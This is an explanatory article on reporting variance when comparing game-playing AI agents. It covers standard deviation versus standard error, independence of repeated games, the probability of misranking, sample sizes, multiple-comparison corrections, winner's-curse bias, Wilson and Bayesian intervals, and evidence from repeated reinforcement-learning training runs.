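# Reporting variance and averaging over repeated games when comparing game-playing AI agents

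## What is averaged when an agent plays a game repeatedly

Researchers commonly measure how well an AI system, or agent, plays a game by averaging its score over several plays. The agent may be a neural network that learned one particular game by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial, error and reward. It may also be a general language model that reads a description or an image of the board and replies with a move, or with a program that chooses moves. Games suit this kind of testing because the rules produce a score without a human judge. But the score varies between plays even when the agent stays the same, because the deck may be shuffled differently or the model may sample a different move. An average over a few plays therefore reflects both skill and luck, and readers need a second number to judge how much luck may have affected it.

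### The usual results table

The mean score in a results table is not always an average over every play. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model agents on 20 new text games whose rules the agent has to discover. Among eleven models running in the same harness (the software that connects a model to the game), Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 80.1 ± 2.7 and GPT-6 Astra second with 76.2 ± 5.5, on a scale where 100 is a reference score for each game. To get these scores, the researchers had each agent play a game five or ten times in a row and kept its best score. They ran three such sequences and averaged the three best scores, so sequences that peaked at 40, 60 and 80 would give 60. Another column averages every play, and there Opus 5.5 has 61.0.

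Papers agree even less on what the number after the plus-minus sign means. Li and colleagues explain in an appendix that theirs is a standard deviation, not a standard error. *RecurSciBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific research tasks, uses the sign for a standard error, as in 0.5053 ± 0.0058. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) gives 95% intervals, computed by resampling whole matches. *Agents of Change* (2025), in which language-model agents play Settlers of Catan, lists average victory points over ten games with no plus-minus figure. A conference checklist reproduced in *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) requires authors to make clear whether an error bar shows the standard deviation or the standard error. In its own entry under that heading, the paper acknowledges that its main table has no error bars.

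A rank doesn't show how far apart two agents' scores are. In *Agents of Change*, a structured version of the basic Catan agent scored 3.80 to the basic agent's 3.60 when GPT-4o powered both, and 2.50 to 3.60 when Mistral Large did. A rank column would place the two agents one place apart in both cases, although the gap was 0.2 points with GPT-4o and 1.1 with Mistral Large.

### Rounds, episodes, iterations and training runs

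An episode is one complete play of a game. Many games divide an episode into rounds. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) uses a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Two players who cooperate throughout finish the episode with 30 points each. The study ran 30 episodes per condition.

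An iteration, or run, is one repetition of the whole evaluation procedure, and the total points are those the agent collects during it. An iteration may contain one episode or many. *GameWorld* (2026) ran a benchmark of 34 games ten times for each of four model-interface pairings. One iteration there covers all 34 games, and the plus-minus figure is the standard deviation of the ten benchmark-wide averages.

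Agents that learn by reinforcement add another level of averaging, because training the same algorithm twice gives two different agents. A hundred test games with one of them describe only that agent. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares a learning algorithm to a subspecies of laboratory rat and each trained agent to an individual rat. In *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), each point on a learning curve averages ten evaluation episodes, but the sample size for a claim about the algorithm is the number of training runs, however many episodes each run contributes. For such a claim, the training run is what statisticians call the unit of replication, the thing that must be repeated independently for the claim to generalise.

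### Where the variation comes from

The obvious source of variation in results is the game's own chance events. In *Seeding for Success*, Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas (2025) measured their effect by fixing the seed, the number that determines a random sequence such as a shuffle. For each of 200 seeds per game, copies of one search-based agent played 1,000 games against each other. In Connect 4, which has no chance events, the first player's win rate varied by 6 percentage points across the middle 95% of seeds. The range was 27 points in Dominion, 52 in Hearts and 99 in a short form of poker, where some shuffles almost determined the winner. In most of the games, the effect grew with the agents' skill, presumably because stronger players waste fewer good cards.

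The agents are another source of variation. Two deterministic programs given the same seed will replay the same game move for move, but a search agent that runs random simulations or a language model that samples its answers will not. A player's seat also affects the result. In three-player Catan, Goodman and colleagues found that the first player won 22% of games on average, where equal chances would give 33%, and that the figure ranged from 4% to 56% depending on the seed.

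An agent's average also depends on which opponents it played, and not only because some are stronger than others. *Who is a Better Player* (2025) set language models against each other at five board games. In every game except chess, it found many loops in which one model beats another, which beats a third, which beats the first. In *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards*, Volz and Naujoks (2020) point out that scores from matches among the entrants are, by design, relative to the other entrants. For benchmarks, they prefer absolute measures, such as a win rate against a fixed set of opponents.

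For trained agents, training also varies from run to run. Patterson and colleagues divide this variation into nature, the random weights each network starts with, and nurture, the stream of experience it then learns from.

When sources of variation are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add, but their standard deviations do not. For example, two sources with standard deviations of 3 and 4 points have a combined standard deviation of 5 points, not 7. *RevengeBench* (2026), whose agents reconstruct a game-playing program's policy from its behaviour, therefore computes separate standard deviations within runs, between seeds and between target programs, and plots them side by side instead of stacking them.

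### Two agents on five boards

In an example with invented numbers, agents A and B each play one episode on each of the same five boards of a puzzle game. Each iteration is one episode, so the number of iterations, n, is 5.

| | Board 1 | Board 2 | Board 3 | Board 4 | Board 5 | Mean | SD | SE | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 42 | 18 | 55 | 31 | 24 | 34 | 14.7 | 6.6 | 15.7 to 52.3 |
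| Agent B | 35 | 12 | 40 | 29 | 19 | 27 | 11.5 | 5.1 | 12.8 to 41.2 |

A's mean is 170 / 5 = 34. The standard deviation (SD) measures how far single scores typically are from their mean. A's scores differ from 34 by +8, −16, +21, −3 and −10 points, and the squares of these differences sum to 870. Dividing by n − 1 = 4 gives a variance of 217.5, and its square root gives an SD of 14.7. Dividing by 5 would give an SD of 13.2, which tends to be too low because the mean is calculated from the same five scores, so it is closer to them than the true mean is.

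The standard error (SE) is the SD divided by √n, here 14.7 / √5 = 6.6. It estimates how much the mean would vary across repeats of the five-board evaluation, each on fresh boards.

A 95% confidence interval is the mean ± t × SE. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution, which accounts for the SD being an estimate. For five scores t is 2.78, so A's interval is 34 ± 18.3. Patterson and colleagues give 4.30 for three scores, 2.26 for ten and 1.96 for a thousand. Using 1.96 for A's five scores would narrow the interval to 21.1–46.9, and if scores are normally distributed, intervals made this way would contain the true mean only about 88% of the time. If the study were repeated many times, 95% of the 95% confidence intervals would contain the agent's true mean.

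Each interval describes only one agent, so we need to test the difference between A and B to tell whether their seven-point gap is more than luck. The next section does this.

### "34 ± 14.7" and "34 ± 6.6"

Both expressions describe agent A's five games correctly. The SD of 14.7 measures how much scores vary between games, so the next board may well bring 20 points or 50. The SE of 6.6 measures the uncertainty in the mean score. Patterson and colleagues stress that with more runs the SD settles towards its true value, while the width of a confidence interval shrinks to zero. If A played 100 boards, the SD would probably still be near 15, but the SE would drop to about 1.5.

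A reader who mistakes A's SE of 6.6 for the SD will expect most of A's games to end between 27 and 41 points, but only one of the five did. A reader who mistakes the SD of 14.7 for the SE will compute an interval from −7 to 75 and conclude that the evaluation was uninformative. Readers can convert between the two only if a table gives n and says which one it reports. Li and colleagues ran three independent sequences per game, so dividing their SDs by √3 gives an SE of about 1.6 for 80.1 ± 2.7 and about 3.2 for 76.2 ± 5.5.

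A standard deviation (SD) estimated from few iterations is imprecise. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) gives its relative uncertainty as about 1/√(2(n − 1)), which is 27% for eight runs. It is 50% for three runs and 35% for the five boards, so the difference between A's SD of 14.7 and B's of 11.5 is not evidence that A plays less consistently.

The t-based interval also assumes that scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, and game scores often don't. Patterson and colleagues describe a standard learning algorithm, DQN, on a small navigation task called PuddleWorld, where roughly one training run in twenty fails badly. A sample of ten runs will contain no failures about 60% of the time. A researcher with such a sample overestimates the mean and underestimates the spread, so the usual intervals are too narrow and centered too high. In their example,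 about 30 runs were enough to estimate the mean accurately.

Wins and losses are a simpler case. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the mean is the win rate p, and the SD is √(p(1 − p)), which is at most 0.5. Goodman and colleagues prove that this formula holds even when the chance of winning differs from shuffle to shuffle, provided each game gets a fresh seed. Points have no such formula, so researchers have to measure the spread of the scores.

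### Totals and averages

Some tables give the sum of points over all games instead of the average. If single games have an SD of σ and are independent, the variance of a total over k games is k times σ², so the total has an SD of √k·σ. Dividing the total by k divides its SD by k too, which leaves σ/√k for the average. With σ = 14.7 and a true mean of 34, the two move apart like this:

| Games played | Expected total | SD of the total | SD of the average |
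|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| 5 | 170 | 33.0 | 6.6 |
| 20 | 680 | 66.0 | 3.3 |

As an agent plays more games, its total score becomes more variable and its average score less so, even though the agent is the same. Totals cannot be compared when agents have played different numbers of games. At 27 points a game, B would score 189 points in seven games and pass A's 170 from five, even though A averages 34. The number of games can become unequal without anyone noticing when a few of one agent's games crash and are left out of the total.

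Plus-minus figures are not comparable when they come from iterations of different sizes. *GameWorld* averages over 34 games within each rerun. If the noise in every game were independent and equal in size, this averaging would cut it by a factor of √34, or nearly six. A small SD across reruns of a whole benchmark can therefore occur even when results in each game vary widely.

### Why the iterations must be independent

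Dividing by √n assumes that the scores are independent. If A's true SD is 14.7 and every pair of its five scores has a correlation of 0.5, the SD of the mean is 11.4, not 6.6. This error is not visible in the sample, because shared luck moves all five scores together, which makes them more alike than independent scores would be and the computed SD too low.

In the extreme case, a deterministic agent plays board 1 five times and scores 42 every time, so the SD is zero and the effective sample size is 1. A language model's scores on that board would vary, but only because of its own sampling. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) states that repeated outputs on one task estimate sampling variability, while new games or participants test broader variation. The SDs in *Learn2Play Bench* reflect sampling variability, since every agent plays the same fixed instances of the 20 games.

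Biologists call the mistake of counting dependent observations as separate ones pseudoreplication. *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) found it in 46% of a random sample of animal studies that treated parents and examined their offspring. The same mistake would be easy to make in the Prisoner's Dilemma study. Thirty episodes of ten rounds yield 300 payoffs per condition, but n is 30 because each round depends on the one before. For example, Tit-for-Tat, one of the fixed opponents, copies the agent's previous move.

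Memory makes whole games depend on one another in the same way. In *From Player to Master* (2026), a separate memory model analyzes each finished game, updates a file of hypotheses about the opponent and gives the player new strategy rules for the next one. A lucky discovery or a false lesson in game 1 can then raise or lower the scores of all later games. Li and colleagues describe an agent that combines ingredients into gems. After one failed combination, it eventually ruled out whole classes of combinations it had never tried, and it scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 over five games. Treating these games as independent gives a mean of 75.2 and an SE of 7.3, but most of that spread comes from learning rather than luck, and the three 83s are hardly separate pieces of evidence.

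When an agent carries memory from one game to the next, the iteration is the whole sequence of games, from an empty memory to the last score. Li and colleagues start every sequence with no memory of the others and compute the SD for each game from three sequence-level results, not from 15 or 30 episodes. The mean then depends on the length of the sequence. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 23 points higher in the late episodes of a sequence than in the early ones, so its average over ten games and its average over five would estimate different quantities, however many sequences were run.

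## How often a few games put agents in the wrong order

In the five-board example, agent A averaged 34 points and agent B averaged 27. Even if A is the better player, some other sets of five games would put B ahead. How often that happens depends on the true gap between the agents, the spread of their scores and the number of games.

### Testing the seven-point gap

The agents played the same boards, and a later section covers the paired comparison that makes use of this. Here we treat their scores as independent, as if they had played different boards, so the variances of the two means add. A's scores have a variance of 217.5 and B's 131.5, so the SE of the difference is √(217.5/5 + 131.5/5) = √(43.5 + 26.3) = 8.4 points.

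Welch's t-test, the standard test for two means whose SDs may differ, divides the difference by this SE, which gives t = 7 / 8.4 = 0.84. The multiplier for the 95% interval comes from the t-distribution and depends on the degrees of freedom, roughly the amount of information behind the two estimated SDs. Welch's formula gives (43.5 + 26.3)² / (43.5²/4 + 26.3²/4) = 7.5 degrees of freedom, so the multiplier is 2.33 and the 95% interval for the difference is 7 ± 19.5, or about −12.5 to 26.5 points.

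The interval contains zero, so the gap is not statistically significant by the usual 5% criterion. If the agents were equally good, about 43% of such studies would show a gap of seven points or more in either direction. This does not show that the agents are equally good. The data are compatible with A being 26 points better and with B being 12 points better, so five games were not enough to tell which agent is better.

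Checking whether two agents' own intervals overlap does not settle whether the difference between them is significant. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, which introduces a software package for analysing small evaluations, lists this check among common practices that do not answer the question. For example, if two means each have an SE of 1 and differ by 3, their 95% intervals extend about 2 points each way and overlap. But the SE of the difference is √2, or about 1.4, so the gap is 2.1 SEs and significant.

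### The probability of misranking

Let A's true mean exceed B's by δ points, let single games of both agents have an SD of σ, and let each agent play n independent games. Each sample mean has a variance of σ²/n, so the difference between the two has a variance of 2σ²/n. It therefore follows a roughly normal distribution with mean δ and SD σ√(2/n). Misranking occurs when this difference comes out below zero, which is δ/(σ√(2/n)) standard deviations below its mean. The probability is

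Φ(−δ / (σ√(2/n))),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

We can take σ to be 13.2, the square root of the average of the two agents' variances. If the true gap is 7 points and each agent plays five games, the difference between their average scores has an SD of 8.4, and the probability that the weaker agent averages higher is Φ(−0.84), or 20%. The table gives this probability for other cases.

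| Games per agent | True gap of 3 points | True gap of 7 points | True gap of 14 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 35% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 20% | 5% |
| 10 | 31% | 12% | 1% |
| 20 | 24% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 50 | 13% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |
| 100 | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The 20% is the share of five-game studies that would put B first if A's true lead were exactly seven points. It is not the probability that B is the better agent, given the scores on the five boards. Nobody knows the true lead, and if it is only three points, the share rises to 36%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

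Readers can also apply the formula to published tables that lack a plus-minus figure, if they can guess the SD. In *Agents of Change*, the Catan study that averaged ten games per agent, one pair of agents differed by 0.2 victory points and another by 1.1. If single games had an SD of 2 victory points, ten games per agent would misrank a pair with a true gap of 0.2 about 41% of the time, and one with a true gap of 1.1 about 11% of the time.

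### How many games are enough

A study is more likely to rank two agents correctly than to find a statistically significant difference between them. With a seven-point gap and twenty games each, A leads in 95% of studies, but its lead is statistically significant in fewer than 40%, because significance requires a lead of about two SEs. The probability that a study detects a gap of a given size is its statistical power, and researchers usually plan for 80%.

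Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, derive the number of runs this takes. A two-sided test at the 5% level calls a difference significant when it exceeds 1.96 SEs. For 80% of studies to pass that threshold, the true gap has to lie another 0.84 SEs above it, since 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 SDs below its mean. So δ must be at least (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n), and solving for n gives

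n ≥ 2 × (2.80 × σ/δ)², or roughly 16 × (σ/δ)².

With σ = 13.2 and δ = 7, this comes to 56 games per agent. The number of games is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so a 3.5-point gap takes 224 games per agent and a 14-point gap takes 14. In the Catan example, again assuming an SD of 2, a 1.1-point gap would take 52 games per agent and a 0.2-point gap would take 1,570.

With five games per agent, a study has only about a one in eight chance of detecting a true gap of seven points. The standard error is 8.4 points, so the observed gap must reach about 19 points to be significant, nearly three times the true gap. If researchers publish only significant results from such small studies, readers will see greatly exaggerated differences.

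Bjarnason and colleagues applied the formula to coding agents. They tested three language models, each in two harnesses and at two temperature settings, and ran every configuration ten times on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Across its ten runs, each configuration's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, with an SD of 0.7 to 1.8 points. At the median SD of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36.

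For large gaps, their table lists very few runs, such as two per agent to detect a five-point gap at the median SD. These numbers hold only if the SD is already known. If researchers have to estimate it from the same two runs per agent, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 4.30 and the power falls from the intended 80% to about 45%. For the largest gaps, the table allows a single run per agent, from which researchers cannot estimate the SD.

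The formula also needs a value for δ, and the gap from a small pilot study is a poor choice. The seven-point gap between A and B has an interval from −12.5 to 26.5, so a plan based on it could include far too few or far too many games. A better choice is the smallest gap that would matter in practice, such as the gap at which a team would switch agents.

### Comparing a whole field of agents

Most results tables rank more than two agents, and the gap that luck alone produces between first and last place grows with the number of agents. If ten identical agents each play five games with an SD of 13.2, each agent's mean has an SE of 5.9. The highest and lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution are on average 3.08 standard deviations apart, so the expected gap between first and last place is about 18 points. The expected gap between first and second place is about 3 points.

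| Identical agents | Pairs to compare | Expected gap between first and last | Expected excess of the winner's mean over its true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 13.7 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 45 | 18.2 | 9.1 |
| 20 | 190 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

Testing every pair does not solve the problem by itself. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so testing identical agents at the 5% level will produce 2.25 significant differences on average. The tests are not independent, because each agent appears in nine of them, but about 60% of studies would still have at least one false positive. A researcher who looks at the table and then tests only the top agent against the bottom one has the same problem, because luck helped put those two agents there.

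Statisticians correct for multiple comparisons by controlling the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.11% for each of the 45 pairs. With five games per agent and typical SDs, two agents would then have to differ by about 41 points for the difference to be significant.

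Some corrections lose less power. In simulations with 3 to 20 agents and up to 100 test items, Arawjo found Šidák's correction, which is only slightly less strict than Bonferroni's, the most reliable for confidence intervals. For significance tests on fewer than 30 items, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure, which can apply a milder correction once a test has separated one pair of agents. If A and B differ, a third agent C cannot be equal to both, so fewer of the remaining pairs can be truly equal. For 30 or more items, Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf procedure, which resamples the data to account for the correlation between agents that faced the same items.

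However, no statistical correction can make up for playing too few games. A study that compares ten agents over five games each can often justify only a few broad groups instead of ten separate ranks.

### Why the winner's score is too high

The last column of the table above shows a separate problem. The mean of whichever agent comes first tends to be too high, because coming first is partly luck. This happens even though each agent's mean is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many studies. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse. When several bidders estimate the value of the same item, the one who overestimates it most tends to win.

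According to *Decision System Engineering* (2026), the winner's score among N equally good candidates is too high on average by the SE times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, which is 1.54 for ten candidates. In the example, this bias is 5.9 × 1.54, or 9.1 points. If the candidates differ in true quality, the bias is smaller because some of the winner's lead is real. When true differences account for half of the variance among the scores, the bias is multiplied by √0.5, which reduces it to 6.4 points. The same calculation applies when a researcher tries ten versions of one agent and reports the best score.

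Measuring an agent's score more precisely can make it less likely to rank first. If ten agents are equally strong, and one has played thousands of games while the others have played only a few, that agent's mean will have almost no error. It will come first only if all nine others score below their true averages, which happens about once in 500 studies. So when agents have played very different numbers of games, the ones with few games tend to fill both the top and the bottom of the table.

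Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much luck had added to the published top score in 14 rankings of language models and agents. They repeatedly drew a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on it and compared the winner's score in the sample with its score on the full benchmark. Their estimate was the average excess, rescaled to the full number of tasks. It ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and was largest on a test with only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, two of the 173 agents shared first place with 79.2%, and the estimated excess was 0.9 points. The top score on that benchmark had risen 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

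The ranks were just as uncertain. The top two agents came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the samples, and the third-place agent came first in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues put 13 agents in a single top tier. To check their correction, they ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The winner's score on the first half was off by an average of 2.38 points across the 14 benchmarks, and the correction reduced the error to 0.73 points.

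Games allow a simpler remedy, because most can generate as many new boards as the evaluator likes. If the winner plays a fresh set of games after the ranking is complete, its average over those games alone has no selection bias. Playing more games in the original comparison also reduces the bias, but slowly. Xu and colleagues calculate that halving the bias among closely matched models takes about four times as many tasks.

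### The standard deviation is uncertain too

All these calculations need a value for σ, and a few games give a poor estimate of it. When scores follow a normal distribution, (n − 1) times the sample variance, divided by the true variance, follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For five games, 95% of that distribution lies between 0.48 and 11.14. A's squared deviations sum to 870, so the 95% interval for its true variance runs from 870 / 11.14 to 870 / 0.48, which gives an interval for its SD of 8.8 to 42 points. This interval extends much further above the estimate of 14.7 than below it, and the SD from a sample this small can understate the true SD by a factor of nearly three.

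Pooling the two agents' scores gives a somewhat better estimate of the SD if their true SDs are equal. The pooled SD is 13.2, with eight degrees of freedom and an interval from 8.9 to 25.3. Detecting a seven-point gap takes about 56 games per agent if the true SD is 13.2, about 26 if it is 8.9, and about 205 if it is 25.3. A pilot of five games per agent is enough to show that a study needs dozens of games, but not whether it needs 30 or 200. Evaluators can get a better estimate of the SD from earlier studies of similar agents on the same game, or from a larger pilot with a single agent.

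### Agents that rarely score

The formulas so far assume that sample means are roughly normal. This holds with enough games, whatever the distribution of single scores, but a few games may not be enough when the scores are very uneven. For example, an agent might score 100 points in one game in ten, when it finds a key or solves a puzzle, and 0 in all others. Its true mean is 10 and its true SD is 30, but it has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of scoring 0 in all of five games. Most five-game studies would therefore find a mean of 0, an SD of 0 and a confidence interval from 0 to 0, which makes the agent look perfectly consistent.

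In another 33% of studies, the agent succeeds exactly once and its mean is 20, twice the true value. The interval then runs from −36 to 76, which is too wide to be of much use. Across all possible outcomes, the nominal 95% interval contains the true mean in only 41% of studies.

When an agent's average depends on rare successes, misranking can be more likely than the normal formula predicts. Suppose this agent averages 10 points and its opponent scores 8 in every game. The opponent still comes out ahead in 59% of five-game studies, although the normal formula never gives more than 50% for a real difference. This happens because five games will probably include none of the better agent's successes. The chance of seeing no success falls below 5% only after 29 games.

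Arawjo's simulations show the same problem in less extreme data. For continuous scores between 0 and 1, with samples of 15 to 100 items, the usual t-interval contained the true mean 91% of the time on average, but only 38% of the time under the worst combination of score distribution and sample size. An alternative method applies a logit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0 and 1, then computes the interval and converts its ends back to the original scale. Its intervals contained the true mean 95% of the time on average and never less than 90%. The method needs scores with a known minimum and maximum, so it works for many games but not for open-ended point totals.

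For a game like the one with the key, the average is also a poor summary. A table describes the results better if it gives the share of games in which the agent found the key and its average score in those games. The first number is a win rate, and statisticians have good methods for win rates even when samples are small.

### The Wilson interval for win rates

The standard 95% confidence interval for a win rate p̂ over n games, called the Wald interval, is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). It fails in the same way as the t-interval above. If an agent wins all five of its games, p̂ = 1, so the square root is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%.

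The trouble comes from calculating the SE with the observed win rate. The Wilson interval, from 1927, uses the unknown true win rate p instead. It contains every value of p for which the observed rate would lie within 1.96 SEs, where the SE is √(p(1 − p)/n). An agent that wins five out of five could easily have a true win rate of 80%, and an SE based on 80% is not zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show the steps. They set the distance between p and p̂ equal to z of these SEs and square both sides, which gives (p − p̂)² = z² p(1 − p)/n. This is a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

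[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The term z²/2n moves the centre of the interval towards 50%, strongly when n is small and hardly at all when n is large. The interval never extends below 0% or above 100%.

| Result | Wald interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 wins in 5 | 17% to 103% | 23% to 88% |
| 4 wins in 5 | 45% to 115% | 38% to 96% |
| 5 wins in 5 | 100% to 100% | 57% to 100% |
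| 14 wins in 20 | 50% to 90% | 48% to 85% |
| 20 wins in 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |

So five straight wins are some evidence that an agent wins more than half of its games, but 14 wins in 20 are not quite enough. The Wilson interval is approximate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) calculated how often a 95% Wilson interval contains the true success rate, across many sample sizes and success rates. In most cases the result was within 2.5 percentage points of the intended 95%. The lowest was 89%, with 11 trials and a true success rate of 95%.

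The formula assumes that the games are independent, but repeated games on the same board are not. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured the resulting error with 16 language models, each of which attempted 99 programming problems five times. A Wilson interval that treated a model's 495 attempts as independent was about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems. For a claim about only these 99 problems, it was about twice as wide as necessary, because it treated fixed differences in difficulty between problems as random variation. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking could not be distinguished.

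In their model, the variance of a score is (b + w/R)/N, where N is the number of problems, R is the number of attempts at each, b is the variance between problems and w is the variance between attempts at the same problem. More attempts reduce only the w/R term. Unlimited attempts would have narrowed the intervals by 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model. The sampling temperature was low, however, and more random agents would gain more. In games, therefore, 20 different boards usually give more information than five boards played four times each. If the claim is about the game in general, n in the sample-size formula is the number of boards.

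The same thing happens when language models play against each other or against fixed strategies. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), trials within one condition shared a game, a prompt and a history of earlier moves. Resampling whole conditions instead of single trials gave confidence intervals a median of 4.1 times as wide as the Wilson intervals.

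### Simulations with small samples

Bowyer and colleagues tested how well common confidence intervals work on small evaluations. The usual formula, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors (SEs), relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which sample means become approximately normal as samples grow. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) and counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate.

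The normal-approximation intervals were too narrow at every size. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and it did so much less often with fewer questions. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, also did poorly. Resampling five zeros produces only zeros, so the bootstrap shows no uncertainty, just like the SD in the example with the key. Wilson intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, even with small samples.

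Bayesian intervals, the other method they recommend, did too. These start by assuming that every success rate is equally likely, then update on the results. For an agent with s wins and f losses, this gives a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution. Unlike Welch's test and the misranking formula, this method gives the probability that one agent is better than another, which is what most readers want to know. If A wins four of five games against a fixed opponent and B wins two of five against the same one, the probability that A has the higher true win rate is 88%.

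For comparisons of two models, the normal approximation again gave intervals that were too narrow when there were few questions. Intervals based on the t-distribution contained the true difference more often, but with very few questions they were more than 100 percentage points wide, too wide to be useful. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one text, which resemble several games on one map. Only a Bayesian model that included the grouping gave intervals that contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size.

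The simulation may favour the Bayesian method, because the true success rates came from the same even distribution that the method assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues repeated the experiments with success rates concentrated at high, low or middling values, the Bayesian intervals tended to be too wide for small samples but were generally at least as reliable as the normal approximation. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the standard formula is good enough once its assumptions hold, but they argue that nobody can tell in advance how large a sample that takes, and that the alternatives are just as easy to compute and no worse for large samples.

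Arawjo's study, the most detailed response, confirms the main finding and makes the problem look worse. With 15 items, Wald intervals contained the true success rate only 69% of the time, against 96% for Wilson intervals. The Wald figure is so low partly because seven of the twelve simulated success rates were at most 10% or at least 90%, where Wald intervals perform worst. On samples of 15 from real benchmark results, Wald intervals contained the true rate 85% of the time. Arawjo also advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items.

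Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for comparing two agents that face the same questions when each answer is right or wrong. Arawjo, however, found that Bonett and Price's adjusted version of the Wald interval did slightly better under the worst conditions, where it contained the true difference 92% of the time, against 89% for the Bayesian method. It also ran about 80 times faster. According to Arawjo, the Bayesian method also gets worse beyond about 125 items. For a few dozen games, the choice between the two methods matters little.

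Neither study offers a reliable way to compare agents over five games. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. That limit is partly a judgement call, because the simulations found that samples of about that size made it hardest to control false positives without losing statistical power.

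## Evidence from large sets of trained game agents

The calculations above depend on assumptions about the distribution of scores. Researchers can check the results by training the same algorithm dozens or hundreds of times, drawing small samples of the scores, and counting how often those samples lead to the wrong conclusion. Here n is the number of training runs. The early studies used simulated robots, and a later, larger study used Atari games.

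### Identical algorithms that seemed to differ

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained one algorithm, TRPO, ten times on Half-Cheetah, a task that rewards a simulated two-legged robot for running, changing only the random seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average learning curve. The curves looked like those of two different algorithms. A t-test between the groups, averaged over the whole of training, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

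This shows that such a split can happen, but not how often. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and in a few of them the two groups will look very different by luck. Still, five runs was typical at the time. Of seven earlier papers that Henderson and colleagues list, three used five runs, one used three and one used between three and nine. The other two reported only their best runs.

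*How Many Random Seeds?* estimates how often statistical tests find a difference between identical algorithms. It opens with an example from Half-Cheetah, in which Welch's t-test finds a significant difference (p = 0.031) between two sets of five runs, although both sets came from the same implementation of the DDPG algorithm. The researchers then took 42 runs of one DDPG variant, repeatedly drew two groups at random and tested them against each other. With five runs per group and a 5% threshold, a bootstrap test found a difference about 10% of the time and Welch's test slightly more than 5% of the time. So a result as extreme as Henderson's should be rare, even though both tests gave false positives more often than the 5% threshold implies.

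More training runs do not remove every spurious difference. Henderson and colleagues also ran three published implementations of TRPO with the same settings. The average scores on Half-Cheetah were 1,939, 834 and 205, with standard errors between 140 and 317. When a paper compares a new algorithm with someone else's implementation of an old one, the difference in scores may therefore come from the code rather than the algorithms.

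### How many runs, and which test

Small samples also miss real differences. *How Many Random Seeds?* compares two variants of DDPG, one that adds noise to the agent's actions and one that adds noise to its network parameters. With five runs each, they averaged 3,523 and 4,905 points, and Welch's test gave p = 0.1. With ten runs each, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323, and p fell to 0.0037.

Using the SDs from the first five runs, the paper calculates that a study would miss a gap of this size 51% of the time with five runs per variant and 19% of the time with ten. Those figures assume a one-sided test, which can detect a lead in only one direction. The usual two-sided test would miss the gap nearly two-thirds of the time with five runs and nearly a third with ten. The SDs were also unreliable, as the first variant looked more variable at five runs (1,341 against 990) but the second did at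 ten (1,454 against 1,086). The paper recommends a pilot of at least 20 runs to estimate the SDs.

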